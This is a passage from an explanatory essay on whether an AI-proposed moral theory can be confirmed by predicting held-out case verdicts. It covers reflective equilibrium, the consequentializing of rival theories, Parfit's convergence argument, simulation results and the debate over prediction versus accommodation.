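# Underdetermination and novel prediction in ethics: can an AI's moral theory be confirmed by cases it was not fitted to?

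## What does it mean to test a moral theory against judgments about cases?

Moral philosophers usually test a general theory of right and wrong by applying it to particular cases. If a theory implies that a surgeon may kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, and almost everyone who thinks about the case finds the killing monstrous, that counts against the theory. Agreement with people's judgments across a wide range of cases counts in its favour. The data are *verdicts*, which are judgments that an act in a particular case is right, wrong, permitted or required.

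Scientists test theories against observations in much the same way, and they, like moral philosophers, can find that two incompatible theories fit all the available data. Scientists then often look for a new observation about which the theories make different predictions. It is much less clear that this works in ethics.

Suppose researchers write four hundred short moral cases, and a panel of people gives verdicts on three hundred of them. The researchers give those cases and verdicts to an AI system, which proposes a general moral theory to fit them. The AI then uses its theory to predict the verdicts the panel will reach, on reflection, about the other hundred cases, which it has not seen before. These are *held-out cases*, meaning that the researchers keep the verdicts on them from the theory's builder and use them only for testing. The researchers lock the predictions away until the panel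 has finished. If the AI turns out to be right about ninety-one of the hundred, does anyone now have a reason to accept its theory, and is it a better reason than the theory's fit with the first three hundred?

### What a moral theory does

A moral theory gives a verdict on a case, based on its facts, and a reason for that verdict. *Scientific Underdetermination and the Analogy to Ethics*, the first part of a book by the philosopher Marius Baumann, treats yielding correct verdicts and explaining them as two separate functions. A list of answers could perform the first function for the cases on the list, but it would not explain those verdicts or give verdicts on any other cases.

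Ruth has promised to repay £500 to a rich acquaintance on Friday, but he has forgotten the loan, and a local food bank would put the money to far better use. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best total effect on everyone's well-being. This favours giving the money to the food bank, unless the damage to trust outweighs the good. Kantians, who follow Immanuel Kant, hold that people must act only on principles they could will everyone to adopt, and must never treat a person merely as a tool. This favours repayment. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that people would accept as fair terms for living together. This also favours repayment, because lenders would probably not accept a rule that lets borrowers cancel their own debts.

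Baumann's *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* describes the textbook picture, in which these traditions disagree about which acts are right and about what makes them right. Some philosophers deny the first disagreement and argue that the best versions of rival theories can agree on whether each act is right or wrong, a relation known as deontic equivalence.

### Reflective verdicts and reflective equilibrium

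Some verdicts are poor evidence because people judge in anger, in ignorance of the facts, or with money at stake. A *reflective verdict* is one that a person still holds after informed, calm and unpressured thought about the case. The idea derives from the American philosopher John Rawls, who worked out an early version in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951).

Rawls began by defining a competent moral judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows the relevant facts, is willing to reconsider, and can imagine other people's interests as vividly as her own. He took care not to define competence by the conclusions a judge reaches or the principles she accepts, because then the agreement of competent judges with a principle would have been no evidence for it.

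He then put conditions on the judgments. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from her decision, must have examined the facts carefully, and must feel certain of her answer. Other competent judges must tend to reach the same answer on similar cases. She must also reach it without consciously applying an ethical principle, because a judgment derived from a principle is not a fair test of that principle. Rawls also admitted only real conflicts of interest and excluded hypothetical cases, which is stricter than most later philosophers would accept. That rule would exclude Ruth's loan and most of the stock examples of modern ethics.

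The philosopher then looks for what Rawls called an explication, a set of principles that, applied consistently, would reproduce the judgments case by case. Matching the judgments was the first of his four tests for principles. The third concerns disputed questions and new cases, where a principle gains credit if nearly all competent judges find its answer acceptable after criticism and discussion. Rawls compared this to an empirical theory's ability to predict facts that nobody yet knows. His example was punishment, a long-standing moral puzzle that a good set of principles might settle to almost everyone's satisfaction. The comparison with science is loose, and Rawls himself said only that the two were "somewhat analogous". His judges hear the principle's answer before deciding whether they can accept it, whereas the panel in the AI experiment reaches its verdicts without seeing the prediction.

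Rawls named the method twenty years later, in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971). He describes a person who starts with some firm convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and looks for principles that fit them. Where principles and convictions clash she may revise either, since even the firmest convictions are only "provisional fixed points". *Reflective equilibrium* is the state she reaches when, after these revisions, her principles and convictions fit together. A new case or argument can upset this equilibrium, and Rawls left open whether everyone who went through the process would reach the same one.

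A reflective verdict is thus an input to the process, and may be revised or rejected along the way. This matters for testing a theory because Rawls held that the best account of a person's sense of justice is the one that matches her judgments in equilibrium, not the judgments she made before considering any theory.

How far the process goes depends on what she has to consider. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she fits principles to roughly the judgments she already has and removes the inconsistencies. A Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), lists the steps as collecting your moral judgments, filtering out the unreliable ones, proposing principles that account for the rest, revising one side or the other wherever they conflict, and repeating. Even this modest procedure can change minds. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective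 Equilibrium* describes people who are at first convinced that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so a rule about age, if it applies over whole lifetimes, need not leave some people worse off than others. Some of them come to think rationing by age could be acceptable.

In narrow equilibrium, one person may settle on a utilitarian theory and another on a Kantian one, each consistent, and the method gives no way to choose between them. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, a person also weighs rival theories and the arguments for them. Norman Daniels gave this version its standard form. His 1979 paper *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (Daniels 1996) rejects the view that a moral theory has only two tiers, judgments and the principles that account for them. Daniels added a third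 tier, the background theories on which the principles draw, such as theories of what a person is or of what morality does in a society. He also required these background theories to rest to some extent on different moral judgments from the ones the principles must match, because otherwise they would only repeat the support the principles already had.

The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the method the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, and observes that philosophers use it far more often than they endorse it. It also notes that a principle may apply to questions on which a person has no judgments yet, such as moral questions about generative AI, and that she is then free to form judgments that agree or disagree with the principle. Held-out cases may well raise such questions. A panel that has already considered the AI's theory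 might lean towards it when forming those judgments, which is one source of the charge that such tests are circular.

### Duhem, Quine and the failed prediction

Getting one case wrong does not by itself show that the AI's theory is false. Philosophers of science study the reason as part of a wider subject called *underdetermination*, the situation in which the evidence fits two or more incompatible theories.

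In *Underdetermination in Science*, the first chapter of his book, Baumann gives an everyday example. He imagines coming home to find the balcony door open. Perhaps he forgot to close it, perhaps the wind forced it, or perhaps his wife came home early. He would expect an open door on any of these explanations, so he can't infer from the open door alone which is right. This case is easily settled, since a neighbour may have seen what happened. Cases are philosophically interesting when nobody has evidence that would decide between the explanations.

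In a 1906 book, the French physicist Pierre Duhem identified one way scientists get into this position. A physicist never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because she needs other assumptions to derive a prediction, such as how her instruments work. If the prediction fails, she learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went much further in 1951. He argued that a person can keep any belief if she changes enough of her others, and that even the laws of logic are open to revision.

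The same structure appears in ethics. Rawls wrote in 1971 that principles lead to judgments only "when conjoined to our beliefs and knowledge of the circumstances". His 1951 paper gives the example of the Inquisition, which defended persecuting heretics on the ground that their teaching increased the number of the damned. One principle might be that the authorities may silence a speaker when this spares other people a far greater harm. Combined with the belief that heresy leads souls to eternal damnation, this principle implies that the Inquisition was at least sometimes permitted to silence heretics. A modern panel will almost certainly say that the Inquisition was wrong to do so.

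The panel's verdict alone does not settle what the defender of the principle should give up. She could abandon the principle. She could keep it and reject the belief about damnation, which is close to what Rawls did. His own principle allowed interference only where evidence supported the expectation of harm, and he found no such evidence here. Or she could keep both and doubt the verdict, arguing that the panel never took the possibility of damnation seriously. An inquisitor and a modern liberal could share the principle and reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about what happens to heretics' followers after death.

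Baumann sets this complication aside by assuming that people arguing over moral theories agree on all the non-moral facts. He calls this a simplification and uses it to isolate a different problem, that rival theories might account equally well for verdicts everyone accepts.

### Accommodation, prediction and the weight of a result

In the AI experiment, the theory's fit with the first three hundred verdicts is *accommodation*, because the AI used those verdicts to build the theory. Its success on the other hundred is *novel prediction*, which means correctly predicting results that were not used to build the theory. The date of a result doesn't matter, so a verdict that philosophers published fifty years ago can still be novel for a theory if its builder didn't use it. *Predictivism* is the view that a result supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated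 it.

How much a result supports one hypothesis over another depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. To use invented numbers for Ruth's loan, suppose the panel has a 90 per cent chance of saying that she must repay if it thinks along Kantian lines, and a 30 per cent chance if it thinks along utilitarian lines. If the panel then says that she must repay, the likelihood ratio is 90 to 30, or 3, so someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally probable should now think the Kantian one three times as probable as the other.

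If a case describes a man who tortures a stranger for fun, both hypotheses make it nearly certain that the panel will condemn him, so the ratio is about 1 and the result supports neither hypothesis over the other. Ruth's loan, by contrast, is a *discriminating case*, one on which the rival theories imply different verdicts. Ratios multiply when results are independent, so four independent results with the same ratio as Ruth's would give a combined ratio of 81. Four slightly altered copies of her story would give a much lower ratio, because a panel that answers one a certain way will probably answer the rest the same way.

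The two hypotheses in this calculation are about how a panel thinks. Whether evidence about how the panel thinks is also evidence about right and wrong depends partly on what moral judgments are. Moral realists hold that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, and that moral judgments are true when they get those facts right. Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement would arrive at, and do not exist apart from it. Expressivists hold that a moral judgment primarily expresses an attitude, such as approval or a commitment to act, and so lacks descriptive content, the term Horgan and Timmons use in *Nondescriptivist Cognitivism* for content that purports to represent the world as being a certain way.

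In 1951, Rawls tried to avoid taking sides on where moral judgments come from. For his purposes, it did not matter whether the verdicts of competent judges came from insight into special moral properties or from emotional attitudes with ordinary psychological and social causes. He thought ethics was objective because there was a reasonable procedure for deciding at least some moral questions.

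## How can the same verdicts support different moral theories?

Two incompatible moral theories can fit the same verdicts because they are deontically equivalent, meaning that they give the same verdict in every possible case and disagree only about why acts are right or wrong. They can also agree on every case that people have considered so far but disagree about some other case. No held-out case can separate the AI's theory from a deontically equivalent rival, so whether such cases can help confirm the theory over a rival depends on which kind of rival it is.

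### Turning a rule against killing into a ranking of outcomes

Some philosophers claim to have a general method for producing deontically equivalent theories. *Consequentialism*, which includes utilitarianism, holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome. To *consequentialize* a non-consequentialist theory is to build a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts. Baumann (2025), in *Going Algorithmic*, traces the method to the philosopher James Dreier. In 1993 Dreier proposed taking whatever features of an act the original theory treats as relevant and including them in the act's consequences. If the original theory forbids breaking promises, the new theory counts the breaking of a promise as a bad consequence.

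Suppose a rule forbids killing an innocent person even to prevent two killings by other people. Two gunmen have each taken a hostage. They will release both if Nadia kills an uninvolved hotel porter, but if she refuses, each will kill his hostage. The rule forbids her to kill the porter, while a utilitarian who counts only deaths would tell her to kill him, since one death is better than two.

The consequentializer begins by counting the killing itself, as well as the death, as part of the outcome. This is an unusual sense of "consequence", because a killing does not cause itself. Dreier calls such things constitutive consequences. Douglas Portmore, the method's best-known defender, lets an act's outcome include everything that would be the case if the agent performed it. But this change alone doesn't make it wrong to kill the porter, because one killing takes place if Nadia kills him and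 two if she refuses, so refusing still has the worse outcome.

Making Nadia's killings worse than everyone else's doesn't work either. Suppose a killing by Nadia scores −3 and a killing by anyone else scores −1. Killing the porter then scores −3 and refusing scores −2, so she should refuse, as the rule requires. But suppose Omar can stop Nadia from murdering someone only by committing a murder himself. His killing scores −1 and hers scores −3, so he should kill, which the rule forbids. No single scale can reproduce the rule, because Nadia's killings would have to be worse than Omar's and Omar's worse than Nadia's.

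Consequentializers therefore give each person a ranking of her own. In Nadia's ranking her own killings weigh more than other people's, and in Omar's ranking his do. If an agent's own killings have weight *w* and everyone else's have weight 1, the value of an outcome relative to that agent is

V = −(*w* × killings the agent commits + killings others commit).

Killing one person to prevent *n* killings by others then scores −*w* and refusing scores −*n*, so refusing ranks higher whenever *w* is greater than *n*. If *w* is 3, neither Nadia nor Omar may kill one person to prevent two killings, but either would have to do it to prevent four. If the original rule is absolute, any outcome in which the agent kills must rank below any outcome in which she doesn't, however many killings other people commit.

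| | Theory with a rule against killing | Consequentialist counterpart (*w* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia kills one to prevent two killings by others | Wrong | Wrong (−3 against −2) |
| Omar kills one to prevent two killings by others | Wrong | Wrong (−3 against −2) |
| Why the killing is wrong | Nobody may treat an innocent person that way | Its outcome ranks lower, relative to the killer, than the outcome of refusing |

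An outcome that is good relative to Nadia need not be good *for* her. Refusing can rank higher from her standpoint even if she is miserable for the rest of her life afterwards. Dreier compares this to chess. A strong move is good relative to the player who makes it, even though her opponent has no reason to welcome it and winning may not improve the player's own well-being. The philosopher Mark Schroeder objects that he understands "good" and "good for" but not "good-relative-to", so he cannot see why anyone should care about it.

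The formula must also be revised to handle other cases. Suppose Nadia knows that she will kill two people next year unless she kills one today. Killing today scores −*w* and waiting scores −2*w*, so the formula requires her to kill today. But theories with rules of this kind typically forbid breaking a rule now to break it less often later. Consequentializers respond by making the ranking relative to times as well as to agents.

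Portmore claims that any remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible world. Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that some theories have no such counterpart. For example, a theory that allows moral dilemmas may imply that a mother who can save only one of her two children acts wrongly whichever she chooses. But when a consequentialist ranks a finite set of options, at least one has no other ranked above it, and that option is permitted. Consequentializers have offered ways to handle dilemmas, as well as acts that go beyond duty, which a theory that always demands the best outcome seems to rule out. Baumann thinks it remains to be seen whether they can solve all the technical problems.

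Portmore's claim also covers only "plausible" theories, so it becomes trivial if he can dismiss every counterexample as implausible. But an AI's theory faces the problem even if Brown is right, because the problem arises when just one rival matches all the theory's verdicts. Such a rival is much easier to construct for a theory built on ordinary rules like Nadia's than for one full of dilemmas.

Philosophers can also do the reverse and *deontologize* a consequentialist theory, building a theory of duties that matches its verdicts. Benjamin Sachs pointed out that one could always list a command for each act the consequentialist theory requires or forbids. Such a list contains no reasons, and Shelly Kagan, describing a similar procedure, called the result a shopping list. Portmore showed how to add a reason. To match utilitarianism, a Kantian can claim that people treat humanity as an end in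 itself if and only if they give equal weight to everyone's interests in deciding what would do the most good. If consequentializing and deontologizing both succeed, every plausible moral theory has at least one rival that agrees with it about every act.

### Does it matter why the killing is wrong?

Dreier himself thinks that consequentializing restates a theory rather than producing a rival to it. The two columns of the table would then contain one theory in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He argues that calling an outcome good has little content beyond what it implies about which act to choose. If he is right, two theories with the same verdicts don't differ, and nobody needs evidence to choose between them.

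Franz Dietrich and Christian List put the opposite view in formal terms in 2017. They represented a moral theory by its reasons, meaning which properties matter in a situation and how they weigh against one another, and distinguished these from the verdicts that follow. Two theories can then reach the same verdicts for different reasons. In Nadia's case, one theory appeals to what she would be doing to the porter and the other to how the resulting outcome ranks. They concluded that anyone who wants to know why an act is right, as well as which acts are right, cannot treat such theories as equivalent. They compared these theories to Quine's rival scientific theories that fit all the same observations, and called the phenomenon "the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content".

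Baumann arrived at the comparison independently and made it the subject of his book. His main reply to Dreier is that explanation has a direction. Suppose that in every possible case an act treats people as ends in themselves if and only if it has the best outcome. The Kantian still holds that the act is right because of how it treats people, and the consequentialist still holds that it is right because of its outcome. Two features can always occur together without being the same feature, and at most one of these explanations is true.

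He also borrows Schroeder's example of Frances Kamm's view that killing the innocent is wrong because persons are inviolable. Nadia's choices can affect whether someone violates the porter, but he is equally inviolable whatever she does. A consequentialist who assigns a large negative value to violations will agree with Kamm about what Nadia must do, but has replaced a claim about the porter with a claim about outcomes. Steven Emet finds this replacement unattractive. If Nadia refuses because her own killing would be so much worse, relative to her, than two killings by gunmen, she seems preoccupied with keeping her hands clean. She does not seem so if she refuses because of the porter's dignity.

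Dreier could answer that these complaints are about wording, and Baumann admits that he can't conclusively refute that reply. But the case for a real difference is stronger when a deontological theory is built to match consequentialist verdicts. A consequentialized theory depends on an unusual notion of consequences, and perhaps a non-consequentialist could accept that notion and find nothing left to argue about. A deontologized theory can attach an ordinary Kantian explanation to the verdicts of ordinary utilitarianism without any such notion. Someone who thinks this theory and utilitarianism differ only in notation must then say the same of the Kantian and utilitarian traditions, which have defined themselves against each other.

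### Is the copy a serious rival?

Even if the copy is a different theory, it might not deserve to be taken seriously. Robert Nozick considered a similar manoeuvre in 1974, granted that it might work, and dismissed it as gimmicky. Philosophers of science have made the same complaint about recipes for building rivals that fit the same evidence as a scientific theory. André Kukla, for example, turns any theory into a rival on which the theory is true while somebody is observing, but the universe follows different laws when nobody is. No observation could distinguish the rival from the original theory, yet physicists would not take it seriously.

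In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, a later chapter of the book, Baumann replies that consequentialized theories are far less strange than Kukla's. Philosophers such as Amartya Sen and John Broome had used broad outcomes and agent-relative values for their own purposes before anyone used them to copy rival theories. Consequentializers also did not invent their method to prove underdetermination, and many of them believe the resulting theories, whereas Kukla readily called his own bizarre.

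Paul Hurley makes a more specific complaint about consequentialized theories. If a philosopher first works out what the rule forbids and then ranks the outcomes of forbidden acts last, the ranking is "an explanatory fifth wheel", because it doesn't help explain why those acts are wrong. Portmore answers that a consequentialist need not work in that order. She can start with judgments about which outcomes a person has reason to prefer, as well as judgments about which acts are right, and bring the two into reflective equilibrium. Portmore gave up utilitarianism partly because it would require him to sacrifice his own child for slightly more total well-being. A parent plausibly has reason to prefer that her own child live, and can recognise this before deciding what morality permits, so the ranking helps explain why she may refuse the sacrifice. A similar reason is harder to find in Nadia's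 case. If the only ground for ranking her one killing below the gunmen's two is that she must not kill, Hurley's complaint applies to that ranking.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, writing about science in 1991, objected that theories produced by recipe are superfluous, because they add no new predictions, and parasitic, because they depend on the original theory for everything they explain. Baumann accepts that a consequentialized theory adds no new verdicts, but it does add a different explanation. He regards parasitism as the more serious charge and answers it with Portmore's point about reflective equilibrium. The consequentializer has to look at the rival theory to learn which verdicts to copy, but this is a fact about how she found her theory, and someone else might have reached the same theory without looking.

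That reply relies on what might have happened, and it would be more convincing if philosophers working independently had actually arrived at incompatible theories with the same verdicts. Baumann agrees that recipes alone will leave people suspicious, so he relies a good deal on a case that uses no recipe.

### Parfit's three theories

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three traditions accept the same moral principles. His versions are:

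- Kantian: everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
- Contractualist: everyone ought to follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.
- Rule-consequentialist: everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.

A rule-consequentialist judges principles by their results and acts by those principles, so she can forbid an act even when it would have the best results. She would probably tell Ruth to repay her loan, because things go better when people accept a principle of repaying debts.

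*Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann 2018) sets out Parfit's argument. Parfit starts from the Kantian formula and asks which principles everyone could rationally will. He claims that everyone has reasons to want the outcomes that are best from an impartial point of view, and that no one's other reasons decisively outweigh these. Everyone could therefore rationally will the principles that make things go best, and Parfit argues that these are the only principles everyone could will. The Kantian principles are then the same as the rule-consequentialist ones. He adds that if only one set of principles is acceptable to everyone, it is very likely also the set that nobody could reasonably reject, which is the set contractualism endorses.

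Parfit's argument depends mainly on the claim about reasons. If a lifeboat can reach either five people on one rock or one woman on another, the woman must be able to rationally will a principle that sends the boat to the five. This requires only that her reason to stay alive does not decisively outweigh the reasons for saving the others, so refusing could also be rational. Several critics reject the claim. Defenders of all three traditions have also complained that Parfit misrepresents their view, and that he gets agreement only by favouring one of the others from the start.

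If the argument succeeds, the three theories share the same principles as well as the same verdicts. No new case could distinguish them, because the same principle would apply to it under each theory. Parfit described Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists as "climbing the same mountain on different sides". He thought he had removed a serious obstacle to believing in moral truth, which is that the best moral theories persistently disagree. In *Parfit and the Case Study of Case Studies*, Baumann (2025) accepts the agreement for the sake of argument but replies that the three groups still disagree about why the principles are correct. Kantians say it is because everyone could will them, contractualists because nobody could reasonably reject them, and consequentialists because they make things go best. Baumann calls this arguably the most detailed example of moral underdetermination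 so far.

Parfit's argument that his three theories agree is hard to dismiss as a gimmick, since it runs to hundreds of pages and none of the theories is a copy of another. But the result doesn't generalise. If one of the theories had been slightly different, they would probably not have agreed, and Parfit never fully reconciled them with act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results. He dismissed consequentializing, which he thought relied on a notion of goodness that nobody ordinarily uses.

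A reader may find it suspicious that theories with such different foundations agree. In the last chapter of his book, *Looking Back and Ahead*, Baumann suggests that philosophers brought the theories together over time. Critics of consequentialism would describe a judge who frames an innocent man to prevent a riot, and consequentialists would respond by changing their account of what makes an outcome good. Defenders of strict duties likewise added exceptions for disasters. Reflective equilibrium encouraged everyone to stay close to common moral judgments. This explanation is believable, though Baumann offers it as little more than a guess.

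But it doesn't fully explain what he needs it to. Philosophers who adjust their theories in reply to counterexamples will make them agree on the cases somebody has raised, but they have no similar pressure to make them agree on cases nobody has thought of. Agreement on every possible case requires either a construction like the ranking for Nadia or a proof like the one Parfit attempted. Without one of these, theories that agree on the cases raised so far may disagree about a new one.

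### Theories that agree only on the cases so far

Suppose two simple principles fit all the AI's cases about lying equally well. One is that a lie is wrong unless it prevents serious harm. The other is that a lie is wrong unless the person who hears it would be glad of it afterwards. In these cases, every lie the panel accepted protected the person who heard it, such as a confused patient or a frightened child. The principles give different verdicts on lying to a man who comes to the door looking for someone he means to kill. The lie prevents serious harm, but he will not be glad of it afterwards. If a held-out case describes him, the panel's verdict counts for one principle and against the other.

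A deontologized theory can likewise fail to match its original on new cases. A consequentialized theory agrees with its original about such cases because it takes over every feature that the original treats as relevant, whereas a list of commands takes over only verdicts. Baumann gives the example of how people should treat a conscious artificial intelligence. If the original theory has an account of what makes outcomes good, it may well apply to the new case, while the list contains no entry for it. Even if the list is improved with general duties, their weights were set to fit the old verdicts and may give a different answer here. The deontologizer can always wait for the original theory's verdict and add it to the list, but then she has not predicted anything.

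Formal work on reflective equilibrium gives some idea of how much the outcome can vary from a fixed starting point. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) presents a computer model in which an agent adjusts her judgments and a theory to each other. The model distinguishes the state she is trying to reach from the process she uses to try to reach it. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a later report by Freivogel and Cacean, compares the original model with three variants, partly to see how often the process ends in the best available state. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) provides the most useful figures for the present question.

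The model works with a short list of sentences and a set of arguments that connect them. The agent starts by accepting or rejecting some of the sentences, and these are her initial commitments. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, together with whatever follows from it. The model scores each combination of commitments *C* and theory *T*, given the initial commitments *C*₀, by the formula

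Z = 0.55 × A + 0.35 × S + 0.10 × F.

A measures how well the theory accounts for the current commitments. S measures how systematic the theory is, and is higher when a few sentences entail many. F measures how faithful the current commitments are to the initial ones. The program chooses the best theory for the commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and alternates until a stopping condition is met. Freivogel calls a theory and its final commitments a full equilibrium when no other combination scores higher and the theory entails exactly those commitments.

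His small example uses the trolley problem. The agent begins with three verdicts: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and a bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The available principle is that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing one. It entails the verdicts about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. The program adopts the principle and gives up that verdict because, at these weights, a more systematic theory counts for more than faithfulness to one judgment. Someone who gave faithfulness more weight might keep the verdict and look for another principle.

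The process can also lead to different results when the weights stay the same. Two theories sometimes score equally well at some step, and the program then picks one at random. Freivogel followed every such branch. He generated 13,000 sets of arguments over seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points, for a total of 26,000. Of these, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. Among those, 10,440 led to only one, while the other 3,181, or 23 per cent, led to two or more, even though the judgments, arguments and weights were the same on every branch from a given starting point.

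Different starting points made agreement much rarer. Freivogel found 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria were the same in only 648 of these pairs, just over a quarter. The process did bring positions closer together, since only 7 per cent of the paired starting positions were consistent with each other, compared with 31 per cent of the paired end positions. In a second set of simulations, with 2,186 possible starting positions for each of thirty sets of arguments, a typical set had only 22 different end positions. The process therefore limits which positions people can end up with, though every sentence and its denial each appeared in at least one end position.

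These numbers come from random sentences with no content, so they don't measure the chance that two moral philosophers will disagree. Freivogel expects less agreement on real moral questions, because they involve many more than seven sentences, which leaves more room for ties, and because there is no agreed formula for the trade-offs. But his simulated agents never talk to one another, and people who discover they have reached different conclusions often have reason to reconsider.

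The simulations also concern only one of the two kinds of underdetermination, the kind in which the rival theories have different consequences. Freivogel identifies each end position by its commitments, and in a full equilibrium these are exactly what the theory entails, so two theories with all the same consequences would count as one. In nearly a quarter of the successful runs, then, the starting judgments left open two or more theories that differ in what they imply. A verdict on a sentence where they differ could help to choose between them, if a panel can agree on it.

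### Theories that nobody has thought of yet

A researcher can look for a case that separates two theories only if she knows both of them. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, and later scientists have thought of another that would have fitted the same evidence equally well. Eighteenth-century physicists, for example, accepted Newton's mechanics without having thought of relativity. Stanford called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. It differs from Kukla's problem because the missing theories are serious ones, and new evidence often does separate them from the accepted theory once somebody has thought of them. Even then, there may always be another theory that nobody has thought of yet.

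Moral philosophers have at least as much reason to worry. Baumann describes two consequentialists who favour sharing wealth more evenly. One thinks that equality is valuable in itself. The other does not, but thinks that an extra benefit adds much less value when it goes to someone already well off. They may recommend the same distribution in every case that a government is likely to face. A philosopher who had thought only of the first view might count each verdict in favour of the poor as further evidence that equality matters in itself. The two views can disagree when a government can reduce inequality only by destroying some of what the rich own, with no benefit to anyone. The first consequentialist would approve if they valued equality highly enough, but the second would not. Nobody would see the point of asking about such a case until someone had thought of the second view.

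An AI might propose more such theories than people do. That would reduce the number of unconceived alternatives without showing that none remained.

Suppose again that the AI's theory gives the right verdict on ninety-one of the hundred held-out cases. Its consequentialized counterpart is right about the same ninety-one and wrong about the same nine. The likelihood ratio between them is 1 on every case and would still be 1 after ten thousand cases. Any reason to prefer one of them would have to be something other than a verdict, perhaps simplicity or a better explanation.

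A rival theory might also fit the first three hundred verdicts but disagree with the AI's theory about twenty of the held-out cases. If the only possible verdicts are "right" and "wrong", exactly one of the two theories is correct each time they disagree. If the AI's theory is correct in seventeen of the twenty and the rival in three, the rival gets seventy-seven held-out cases correct in total, and all the evidence for preferring the AI's theory comes from the twenty cases where they disagree.

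## Why might predicting a result confirm a theory more than fitting it?

The researchers could instead have given the AI all four hundred verdicts at the start, and it might have proposed the same theory. That theory would still agree with seventeen of the twenty disputed verdicts, but predictivists think those seventeen support it more strongly if the AI predicted them.

Philosophers have argued about this since at least the nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance and must therefore be true. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes would impress "the ignorant vulgar" and was surprised that scientists took them seriously.

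Mill's position has an awkward consequence. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine three scientists. The first predicts a result, tests it and is right. The second collects evidence and then alters her theory to fit it. The third does the same in secret, then announces the result as a prediction. Most people would say the third has cheated. But if a prediction is worth no more than a fit, she has lied about something that makes no difference to how well the evidence supports her theory.

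Whewell's position is awkward too. How well evidence supports a theory seems to depend on what the theory implies and what the evidence is, and both are the same whichever came first. If two people write down the same theory, one before seeing the evidence and one after, it would be odd if the evidence supported the first person's theory more than the second's.

### What makes a prediction novel?

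Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos thought that a prediction was novel only if nobody knew the result when the theorist built the theory. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if each new theory in it predicted some new fact and experiments confirmed at least some of these predictions. On this view, the support for a theory can depend on whether an astronomer happened to observe the right planet before or after the theory was built.

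In 1973 Elie Zahar suggested that a fact is novel, whenever it was discovered, if it did not belong to the problem that the theorist was trying to solve. His example was the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun moves slightly over time in a way that Newton's theory did not straightforwardly explain. Astronomers knew about this long before Einstein, but Zahar claimed that Einstein had not used it to construct general relativity. Michael Gardner later pointed out that the example didn't match the definition, because a theorist may hope from the start to explain a fact and still build her theory without using it. Most philosophers now define novelty by whether the theorist used the result to build the theory, as in the AI experiment.

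This definition still makes the support for a theory depend on what the theorist was thinking, which the philosopher John Worrall has tried to avoid. He asks whether anyone needed the result to arrive at the theory. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine the lamp through two slits, measure the pattern of bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength from it. The completed theory now fits the bands, but they support it only if there is already some other reason to think that light is a wave. If she then correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that result also supports the idea that light is a wave.

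The formula for Nadia's choices has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify how many times more her own killings weigh than other people's. Call that number *w*. Suppose a panel says that she must not kill one person to prevent two killings, but must kill one to prevent four. These verdicts put *w* between 2 and 4. They are only weak evidence that people weigh killings this way, since they were used to set *w*. The formula now implies that Nadia must kill two people to prevent nine killings, because 2*w* is less than 8. If the panel agrees, its verdict is better evidence for this way of weighing killings, because it wasn't used to set *w*.

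In 1974, Alan Musgrave instead counted a result as novel for a theory if the best available rival did not also imply it. The verdict that it is wrong to torture a stranger for fun would not be novel in this sense, even if the AI had never seen it, because every serious rival implies it too.

### Mendeleev's missing elements

By the middle of the nineteenth century, chemists knew of more than sixty elements but had found little order among them. Dmitri Mendeleev noticed that when he arranged them by atomic weight, similar properties recurred at intervals. His table had gaps, which he claimed belonged to undiscovered elements. In 1871 he named three of these elements eka-aluminium, eka-boron and eka-silicon and described their properties in detail. Chemists later found all three and called them gallium, scandium and germanium.

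Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, took this as evidence that scientists give extra weight to predictions. By his account, chemists were sceptical in 1871, but after gallium and scandium were discovered, they expected the third element, germanium, to be found as well. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, four years before germanium was found. His 1871 table already had 62 elements, so two more were a very small addition to the evidence. Maher concluded that chemists must have been impressed because Mendeleev had predicted those two.

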